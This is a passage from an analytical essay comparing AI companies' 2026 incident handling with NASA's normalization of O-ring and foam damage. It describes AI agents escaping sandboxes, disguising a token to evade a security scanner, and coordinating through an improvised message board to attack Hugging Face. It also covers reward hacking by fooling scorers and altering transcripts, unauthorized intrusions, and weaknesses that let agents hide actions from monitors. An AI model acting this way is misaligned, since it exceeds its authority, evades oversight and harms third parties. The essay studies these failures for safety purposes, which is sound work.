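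A deliberate concession could still lead to normalization later. New employees inherit the weaker policy, and it becomes the baseline for judging the next proposal, much as NASA's reviewers inherited the decision to fly with eroded O-rings.

Anthropic's February policy also made some of its promises easier to check, because it introduced a public roadmap of safety goals. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success, but anyone can compare the result with the original promise. That makes it harder for a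 standard to weaken unnoticed, although the company abandoned a more important commitment in the same revision.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

The companies' incident reports are better evidence of how staff respond when something goes wrong than their policies, which reveal little about it. The earliest of the major cases at OpenAI looks at first like a success.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Staff had limited, monitored access to it inside the company and found that it often kept looking for a way around a restriction when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

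In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. The model wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

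OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted this behavior. Staff noticed it, treated it as serious and paused access. They then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviewed the model's whole sequence of actions and could stop the model. Nothing in this part of the account resembles normalization.

The decision to restore access is harder to judge. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations and reported that its safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before. It classed all the missed actions as low-severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The damage might have been small, but the timeout was luck. In its account, OpenAI does not report setting a limit before the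 replay on the number or kind of misses that would have kept the model offline.

OpenAI also wrote that its first safeguards had been deliberately conservative and that it was adjusting them to interrupt users less, without weakening them. This is sensible maintenance, because people can learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms. But a standard could also slip a little with each adjustment, and a record of which alerts OpenAI removed, and why, would help show whether it had.

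### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they could download software through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in training runs in May, when agents received tasks they could not complete because they could not access the files they needed. On 12 May one of them left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added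 their own, turning the service into an improvised message board.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to recognize the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What they saw | Who saw it | How they responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | No escalation reported |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, traced to agents using Artifactory to communicate and move around | On-call responders | Advised that the test need not stop |
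| 5 July | An intruder's account with administrator-level control of Artifactory | Incident responders | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Incident responders | Stopped the test |

By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 joined the attack.

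#### What fits normalization

Structural secrecy fits these events best. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders identified it again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. The lesson of the long-horizon model had not spread far enough either, as OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding and had given less attention to research tests like ExploitGym.

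The repair on 5 and 6 July also resembles the way Thiokol and Marshall handled burned O-rings. Responders found and closed the software flaw that the agents had used, then went back to testing without removing the reason the agents kept looking for flaws. Many ExploitGym tasks seem to have been impossible, like the tasks that set off the trouble in May. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board.

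Familiarity with reward hacking may have made the warnings easier to dismiss. OpenAI's report calls it a common problem, present in every current frontier language model, and says that developers sometimes want clever shortcuts. A responder who learned in June that agents were misusing a software service during a hacking test might have taken it for another case of a known nuisance. This is a guess, because the report does not explain the decision to let the test continue.

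OpenAI and METR also describe the agents' goal differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, and that they had researched ways to alter their own transcripts. Both are reward hacking, but stealing solutions sounds much more like ordinary cheating than hundreds of agents organizing to deceive the scorer.

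#### What does not fit

Less than seven weeks passed between the first known sighting of the message board and the attack. The O-ring decisions were made over years, and each one left a signed justification that reviewers used the next time. OpenAI's report describes no similar justifications. The 27 June decision was the clearest acceptance of an anomaly, but there is no evidence that the May sighting served as its precedent, and the people who made the decision may not have known about it. When responders found a more serious compromise on 5 July, they shut down the service rather than accept the compromise as normal.

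The case looks more like Barry Turner's incubation period, in which warnings are overlooked or misread. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) accurately says that the company "missed and failed to act on" them, but that phrase covers two different failures. Better monitoring helps people who miss a signal, but those who see it and think it is harmless need a reason to doubt their own judgment.

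Hindsight also makes the 27 June alert look clearer than it was. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". Judging the responders fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had investigated without finding a problem. In September, Mother Jones cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails, most of them with no known harm. Among so many incidents, one alert could understandably seem routine. But a company with that many to review has probably been tolerating a lot of them.

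Almost everything known about how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company limited the outside investigators to events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives a formal starting date of 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. Its review did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own response, so METR could describe the agents in detail but could say very little about whether people had grown used to their behavior.

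OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from METR's report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in had affected some decisions during drafting and editing. This gives some support to Barkett and colleagues' fourth mechanism, although OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not have to invite them.

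### Government websites and Anthropic's tests

In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI disclosed this to Australia in September, about three months later. The delay could mean that nobody at the company had noticed, or that someone had noticed and did not think it worth reporting. The first explanation is plausible because OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity after the Hugging Face breach. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

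OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what to call such events. OpenAI said in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government sites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that it did not consider these interactions breaches. The Associated Press wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, published by the Los Angeles Times, that the evaluation group Transluce had revealed that OpenAI agents "hacked" US and Australian government websites. The label matters because it affects who has to respond and how urgently, as NASA's "in-family" label did for foam strikes. OpenAI may be right that the interactions with US sites were not breaches, but outsiders would need the technical details to check.

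Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The tests had therefore been unsafe for more than three months. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's first public statement about Hugging Face, so OpenAI's incident may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed the intrusions before July, nobody could have normalized them, and the failure was one of detection.

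Both companies had a general warning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before the summer's disclosures. A company that knew models were escaping from test environments elsewhere had good reason to check its own.

"Misconfigured" is also only a partial explanation. A wrong setting can explain how a model reached a real computer. If the model had signs that the target was real and continued anyway, Anthropic has an alignment problem as well as a configuration problem. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, praised Anthropic's efforts in October but complained that many there believe "all the problems are prosaic". Staff who believe this could fix every faulty setting and still miss a pattern in how their models behave.

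Anthropic did not treat the incidents as routine once it had found them. It stopped external cybersecurity tests, paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, and raised its official risk assessment in September.

### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI's responses to incidents became stronger for most of 2026. In June its responders let a suspicious test continue. In July they took one service offline for repairs, then shut down the whole family of research models involved after discovering the link to Hugging Face. If AI companies were simply getting used to bad behavior, their responses should have weakened as incidents accumulated.

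In August OpenAI slowed its model development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and kept a significant number of other workloads paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

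In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It did far less damage than the July attack, but OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is strong evidence against a simple account of normalization, because OpenAI's models had been exceeding their authority since at least May, and by September the company treated that behavior as a reason not to release a product.

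OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. But an analyst told the Associated Press that calls for caution could also benefit AI companies by attracting investors before a public share offering and helping the biggest companies keep out smaller rivals. A pause may serve both safety and commercial interests, but a company that pauses over an incident is still treating it as abnormal, whatever its motive.

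#### How OpenAI decided to resume

During the 11-day September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded, finding previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. It explained that its tests had found no way for agents to get online both easily and without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

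The tests could clearly have gone badly, and they led to repairs, so they meet one of the main conditions for learning. But OpenAI's statement would still have been true if the tests had found a route that was difficult to exploit or that monitors could see. Agents had already found difficult routes in July. OpenAI may have set this standard before the tests, or it may have described the results in the most favorable way afterward.

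On 22 October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Independent confirmation would have been especially useful because the company had relied on its monitors when it resumed training.

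#### A delay without an incident

OpenAI published another safety framework on 18 November, this time covering a model's whole life cycle, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) called this a pause in releases, but Business Standard describes a delay of at least six weeks in training. Amodei said Anthropic wanted more time to improve security and alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

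Anthropic's pause is unlike anything in the O-ring record. NASA postponed launches over faults it recognized, but it did not stop flying to redesign the joint until the joint had destroyed a shuttle. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time.

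The timing makes Barkett and colleagues' test hard to apply. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes new evidence that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own development, which is safety information. On 19 November, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest public share offering ever. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the day before, critics had published a statement about the company's risk-taking that gathered more than 1,000 signatures. Anthropic could have been responding to the evidence, to the criticism, or to having enough money to afford a delay.

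The strongest responses of 2026 also came after the Hugging Face breach became public, when any company would have been cautious. Many of NASA's reforms after Challenger did not last, and a few months of pauses can't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic will respond the same way after a long period without a public embarrassment. Anthropic's January decision will be an early indication. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the progress on security, which leaves the standard to his judgment.

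## What sincere concern about safety does and does not prevent

Amodei may judge quite sincerely whether Anthropic has made enough progress to resume training. NASA's booster engineers were sincere too, and their record suggests a short argument against relying on sincerity:

1. The engineers who accepted damaged O-rings cared about safety.
2. Normalization changes what people think is dangerous, however much they care about avoiding danger.
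3. Caring about safety therefore does not stop normalization.

Barkett and colleagues write that normalization "does not require villains", and that when a company has a stake in the safety standards it sets, normalization can proceed "regardless of individual or institutional good faith". The shuttle record shows that sincere people can normalize a danger, but it doesn't show that sincerity makes no difference. To test that, someone would have to compare similar organizations whose staff differed in how much they cared about safety.

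### What concern did at NASA

There is good evidence that the engineers cared about safety. They had held up an earlier flight for two months, and they argued against launching Challenger. The motives of the four Thiokol executives who reversed the engineers' recommendation are less clear. But even if those four were thinking only of their customer, sincere concern had not stopped engineers from accepting O-ring damage for years before that.

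The second premise is too strong. People who care look harder, and what they find can change their minds. Boisjoly studied the burned O-rings and decided his company had made a mistake. Rodney Rocha begged for pictures of the wing before Columbia was lost. If nobody had cared, managers would have had no objections to overrule.

Concern also helped make the damage look acceptable. The stronger leak check, meant to catch faulty rings, caused more of them to burn. Reviewers justified the next flight using the engineers' calculations of how much erosion a ring could survive. A careless group would have produced much less documentation, which outsiders might have found easier to challenge.

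Caring about safety affects what engineers believe, but not reliably in the right direction. Accidents among engineers who cared show that concern sometimes fails, not that it is useless. NASA, for example, grounded its whole fleet in 2002 over faults that its staff thought could destroy a shuttle. Concern protected fairly well against dangers that people recognized, but poorly against those they had already explained to their own satisfaction.

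### Why AI laboratories might be different

NASA's managers thought the risk of losing a shuttle was tiny, but some AI researchers think their own industry may kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10 percent within a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and was later chief scientist at the UK government's AI safety institute, put the risk of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

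People who expect disaster unless something changes should be less likely to become complacent. A NASA manager could treat each burned O-ring as an exception to a safe record, but they have no reassuring belief to defend. Still, a few prominent forecasts don't show how common this view is inside AI companies, and those forecasts are mostly about future systems. A researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance of human extinction within ten years and still sincerely consider this month's model safe to release.

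AI researchers can also learn from Challenger, and writers have been applying Vaughan's idea to their industry since at least 2025. This is probably a small advantage, because NASA knew the Challenger story as well as anyone in 2003, and its managers still didn't see that the foam strikes were like the burned O-rings.

A more important difference is that worried staff at AI companies have made their concerns public before a catastrophe, in a July 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Boisjoly and Ebeling wrote their warnings in company documents, which outsiders read only after seven people had died.

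On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". PBS reported his claim that the two companies focused more on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety.

Coxon's resignation had visible effects. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) calls it the turning point in a short period that ended with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI calling for slower development. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) also thinks Coxon provided the tipping point. But his influence is hard to separate from that week's other events. OpenAI had just launched Astra while admitting that its models were getting harder to monitor, Anthropic disclosed another intrusion, and outside researchers linked OpenAI's agents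 to a May cyberattack.

The public warnings reached people with the power to act, but those people did not have to agree. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax", and the safety accord that he and six companies signed later that month was voluntary.

Some concerned people have also gained formal authority. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. According to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, the committee has the final say on safety decisions, and Christiano wrote on joining that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. None of the Thiokol engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had a vote. If Christiano's committee uses its authority, that could distinguish OpenAI from NASA more than the number of worried employees does.

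### How far to trust people who leave

Departing staff have seen things outsiders can't, but they are not a representative sample. The people who resign publicly are rarely those who think their company is doing a good job. A dozen alarmed resignations could come from a company where most people share the alarm or one where hardly anyone does.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. In 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, which was often most of their pay, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. The number of public critics therefore depends partly on how much money people would lose by speaking out.

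Willingness to give up equity is some evidence of sincerity. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November to donate his. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Coxon's pledge is better evidence than Thomas's statement, but neither shows that the man is right about the danger.

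Testimony is most useful when others can check what it describes. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. A longer extract in McGilchrist's *AI and me and a hero called Mrinank* includes his remark that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". That sounds like production pressure, but Sharma did not name a decision it had changed, so his letter provides little evidence about normalization.

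### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". As recently as 10 September, he was advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency.

Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing systems, finding out what goes wrong, and improving the safeguards in response. According to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, in *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, he argued that a company that works by trial and error is bound to have failures from time to time, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. In an NPR interview carried by the radio station WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety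 lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that the method had worked well for chatbots but was not nearly careful enough for agents that act in the world.

His criticism is broader than the word "deployment" suggests. He objected to a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as Mint quotes him. One of his examples was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents responsible were in an internal test. In another, a monitor raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

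Iterative deployment could encourage normalization in a way that NASA's procedures did not. The booster engineers had expected no erosion, so the first burned ring surprised them. A company that expects to find problems after release may see an incident as a sign that its method is working. That view can be correct when the problem is small and the company fixes the cause, but it becomes dangerous if staff stop asking whether they should have prevented the incident.

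Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making airplanes fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. He wanted AI companies to adopt the redundancy of those industries. In the NPR interview, he gave the example of a tired airport mechanic who checks the wrong box but doesn't cause a crash, because other safeguards catch the mistake.

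This is a serious gap if Robinson's experience was typical, but filling it would not be enough. NASA, Thiokol and Boeing all employed many people who knew how to make vehicles fly safely. Those people had procedures and habits of analysis from experience, but NASA engineers following those same procedures repeated the mistaken judgment from one flight to the next. Robinson also wanted new science to ensure that more capable models choose safely when nobody is watching, and aviation has no established method for that.

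#### The replies

OpenAI did not accept that its culture was broken. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. He also listed improvements to security, training, outside evaluation and real-time monitoring. The pauses fairly answer the charge that OpenAI only sprints ahead. But most of the other measures repair weaknesses that incidents had already exposed, which is the pattern Robinson was criticizing. The published reply also does not address his point about expertise.

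Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was more receptive. He described Robinson as sober and thoughtful, with no preformed views about existential risk, and called the point about safety engineering from other fields "substantial and correct". But Achiam thought practices suited to the models of 2025 had only recently become inadequate. Zvi disagreed. He argued that OpenAI should have prepared earlier and that even the culture Robinson wanted would not be enough for superintelligence.

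Robinson and Achiam both believe the old approach worked until recently. They may be right, since a chatbot can do less damage than an agent with access to computer systems. But like the shuttle's safe flights, a period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the approach was sound, however sincerely people looked for problems.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy research lead, wrote that he regretted helping to popularize iterative deployment. He thought it might briefly have made sense in the GPT-3 era, but not after people had linked many deaths to AI. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the approach had been "a massive success", and that if AI had now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company would have learned this through iterative deployment.

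There is some merit in roon's reply, because some failures are hard to predict and OpenAI did learn from the incidents of 2026. But by this reasoning, a release without problems is a success and a harmful one is a useful lesson, so no outcome could count as evidence against the method.

Brundage said he had no regrets if the term only meant getting some experience of the real world. But he complained that it had become a license for sloppiness, with companies releasing products they already knew were flawed, in ways that sped up shipping but not learning. Anyone who defends a release as a way to learn could therefore say beforehand what the company expects to find out and why it can't find this out more safely. If nobody can say this about a release with a known flaw, the company is simply accepting the flaw.

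### How concern could make things worse

Concern about safety may give some people a reason to hurry. If a company's leaders believe that someone will build very powerful AI regardless, and that their company is more careful than its rivals, they can argue that falling behind would make the world less safe. Managers at Marshall had no comparable argument for launching Challenger on a cold morning.

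This belief has affected at least one policy, since Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause. The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* quotes Mark Chen, the company's research chief, telling MIT Technology Review that OpenAI would not "shoot ourselves in the foot and take ourselves ...". A company that cared only about revenue could say the same. Ordinary rivalry is also easy to find. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI put its model to work on a famous mathematics problem after seeing rumors that Anthropic had already solved it.

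The belief may be true of some company, but the leaders of any company can hold it about their own and use it to defend almost any release. Leaders do not always act on it, as when OpenAI suspended training in September despite the competitive disadvantage. There is no direct evidence that the belief has led anyone to misread an anomaly, so it is better supported as a cause of deliberate compromise than of normalization.

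Auditing a colleague who obviously cares about safety can seem unnecessary or even insulting, so trust may also replace checking. Barkett and colleagues describe something like this before the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the certification work, and after decades of mostly successful collaboration, trust had become "a substitute for independent verification". When FAA engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

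This is evidence about aviation, but the FAA was trusting Boeing's record and competence at least as much as its motives. For AI companies, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Zvi found a greater sense of responsibility at Anthropic than at other laboratories. He also met people there who expected to muddle through because they were better at "operational excellence" than their competitors. If many of their colleagues agree, they may be treating the company's seriousness as a reason to believe its systems are safe. Anthropic's unsafe cybersecurity tests went on for more than three months, which shows its checks were inadequate but doesn't show that trust was the cause.

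A third possibility is that the most worried people leave, and those who remain gradually settle on a lower standard. Daniel Kokotajlo said in 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on long-term risks were gone, according to Nolan (2025). Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* reports that after Coxon's resignation, Joe Benton left Anthropic and three researchers left Google DeepMind. OpenAI also lost its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, and dismissed three safety researchers for what it called policy violations involving sensitive information.

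Nobody has shown that standards fell because safety staff left. To find out, researchers would need to know who replaced them and whether their replacements judged similar findings more leniently. OpenAI's responses to incidents became stronger during 2026 while several of its safety staff were leaving, which counts against a simple version of the idea that departures lower standards. Leaving can also raise standards from outside, as Coxon's resignation may have done.

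Staying might not have achieved more than leaving. Boisjoly and Ebeling stayed at Thiokol, and its managers still withdrew the recommendation against launching Challenger. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but thought it nearly impossible at OpenAI's pace. If he was right, OpenAI lost less by his departure than it seems, because the company had already left him little time to use his influence.

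Finally, fear of a future catastrophe could make present problems look minor. Compared with human extinction, a model that cheats on a coding test or escapes from a sandbox may not seem worth delaying a launch for. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The case of Robinson, who noticed the lack of ordinary safety engineering, is mixed. Zvi describes him as not very worried about existential risk, which would fit the idea, but Robinson told NPR that loss of control worried him more than nearer dangers such as attacks on power and water systems.

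Fear can also make people take small problems more seriously. Zvi expects far worse dangers from superintelligence than from current models, and he reads system cards closely for early signs of them. People who are skeptical of the larger danger can dismiss anomalies too. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website, where a spam filter caught it. AI Central, which thinks the companies profit from public alarm, lists this among several incidents that "deflated" on closer inspection. The filter prevented any harm, but that does not explain why the model made up the tip.

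## Safeguards against normalization and the evidence for them

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the memory of the accident to make people at NASA scrupulous only for a while. It gave this as its reason for wanting NASA to change how it made decisions as well as repair the shuttle. An organization needs safeguards that still work when people stop worrying or worry about the wrong danger.

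Several safeguards might interrupt normalization, each at a different step. Most of the evidence for them comes from accidents in which a safeguard was missing or failed. The rest comes mainly from research on near misses and a long study of air traffic controllers.

### Limits and waivers that expire

The baseline moves because people compare each anomaly with the last one they accepted. If they write down a limit beforehand, they can compare each anomaly with that instead. If a waiver has an end date, someone has to argue the case again to extend it, rather than letting the old approval stand.

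NASA had versions of both safeguards, and neither worked. Shortly before Columbia's last launch, tests showed that several of the rings attaching the boosters to the fuel tank were too weak to meet NASA's requirement that each withstand 1.4 times the greatest expected load. According to the Board, the chair of one meeting heard a cursory briefing, held no full technical review, and cut the requirement to 1.25 to fit the launch schedule. Each waiver of the O-ring launch constraint covered only a single flight, but Mulloy kept issuing new ones.

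So the limit should belong to someone who doesn't need the launch to go ahead. Its definitions should also stay stable, because people can get around a strict limit on debris by renaming the debris. The Board told NASA and its contractor at Kennedy to return to the industry's ordinary meaning of "foreign object debris" and drop the separate category of "processing debris", which it considered statistically deceptive.

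In one encouraging case, NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year after a large piece of foam came off the tank in July 2005, on the first flight after Columbia, even though the foam missed the orbiter. But by then everyone knew that foam could kill a crew, so this was an easier test than whether a limit holds for a fault that has never hurt anyone.

### Reviewing accepted anomalies together

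Reviewing all the deviations an organization has accepted can expose a trend that is hard to see in individual decisions, especially if the review has its own date and no launch depends on it. The Board wanted NASA to recertify the shuttle, from individual materials up to the complete vehicle, before flying it beyond 2010. NASA had carried out a ten-year review after Challenger, but the Board thought it lacked rigor and had not combined the findings on separate parts.

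Airlines have far more anomalies to review. Peter Madsen, one of the researchers behind the study of NASA's uncrewed missions, and colleagues at Georgetown University examined the safety data of 64 US carriers from 1990 to 2007. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines learned well from accidents but ignored many less obvious near misses. Madsen said crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of flights. No airline could investigate all of those in depth, so he suggested looking first at events the industry once considered unacceptable but now sees so often that they pass as normal.

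Reviewers can also bring their old conclusions to a review. Thiokol and Marshall laid out the full O-ring history in August 1985 and still recommended flying. The people who had accepted each burned ring were badly placed to reconsider the whole series. A review like this probably needs newcomers, who should start from the original requirement.

### Showing that it is safe to proceed

NASA already had the right rule about the burden of proof, which was that contractors in an ordinary Flight Readiness Review had to show that their hardware was safe to fly. NASA did not apply that rule on the night before Challenger's launch or while Columbia was in orbit, so restating it would have added little.

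The Board's better idea was to gather the evidence automatically. It recommended that NASA change its agreement with the National Imagery and Mapping Agency to make pictures of every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement. It also wanted crews to inspect the heat shield early in every mission and the state of the launch cameras to be a formal criterion for launch. Under those rules, Rodney Rocha would not have had to beg for pictures of Columbia's wing or prove a "mandatory need."

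Standing orders work only for evidence that someone thought of in advance. Standing orders for pictures would not have helped with Challenger, where the missing evidence was a test of a complete joint in the cold.

The rule also needs a stated level of acceptable risk. Nobody can prove that a shuttle or an AI model is completely safe, and staff who are required to prove it will learn to produce something that only looks like proof. Barkett and colleagues also warn about staged releases, in which a company gives a new model to more people step by step. If each step happens by default unless someone shows a failure, the burden of proof falls again on the people urging caution.

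### NASA's independent technical authority

Production pressure is hardest to resist when the person judging the hardware is also responsible for the schedule. The Board therefore recommended a separate Technical Engineering Authority for the shuttle. It would set the technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would also analyze trends, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and decide which events counted as anomalies. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

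An independent authority with the power to decide what counts as an anomaly could have mattered in October 2002, when the shuttle program's own managers gave the foam strike on Atlantis the lower status of an "action". Someone with no launch date to meet would have made that decision instead. They might still have decided the same way, since NASA's safety office shared the managers' view of foam.

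The Board wanted NASA to produce a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again, and to report its progress to Congress every year. NASA took the criticism seriously. It had ignored Vaughan's Challenger book for years, but now it asked her for advice on the reorganization. It also created technical authorities for engineering and for safety. In 2017, however, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that people holding these posts in NASA's human exploration programs also had program roles, including managing resources. GAO warned that dealing with cost and schedule could impair their independence, and noted that investigators had linked this kind of tension to the loss of Columbia.

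GAO recommended that NASA stop giving one person both jobs. NASA only partially agreed. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Warns NASA to Avoid Management Mistakes*, NASA insisted that the arrangement "has been understood and successfully implemented", but planned to separate the roles as work moved from design to integration and testing. That may be late, since NASA and Thiokol had accepted the first departure from the booster joint's design before any shuttle flew.

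In 2024, NASA launched two astronauts on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose thrusters failed on the way to the International Space Station. The astronauts returned safely in another company's spacecraft, months late. An independent team finished its investigation in November 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, and NASA released the report the following February. Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded* quotes the investigators as blaming "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" as well as hardware. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the most troubling failure was "decision making and leadership", Michigan Public (2026) reported.

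These criticisms are of leadership in general, so they don't establish whether the technical authorities missed the problems or were overruled. Starliner therefore shows only that having such posts did not prevent the bad decisions.

NASA's response after the flight is more reassuring. Although nobody died, NASA put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, alongside Challenger and Columbia. It also acknowledged its own part. Isaacman said that Boeing had built the capsule but NASA had accepted it. NASA thus treated a near miss as a failure rather than a success, though it took more than a year and a half after the launch to do so.

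### Dissent that gets a written answer

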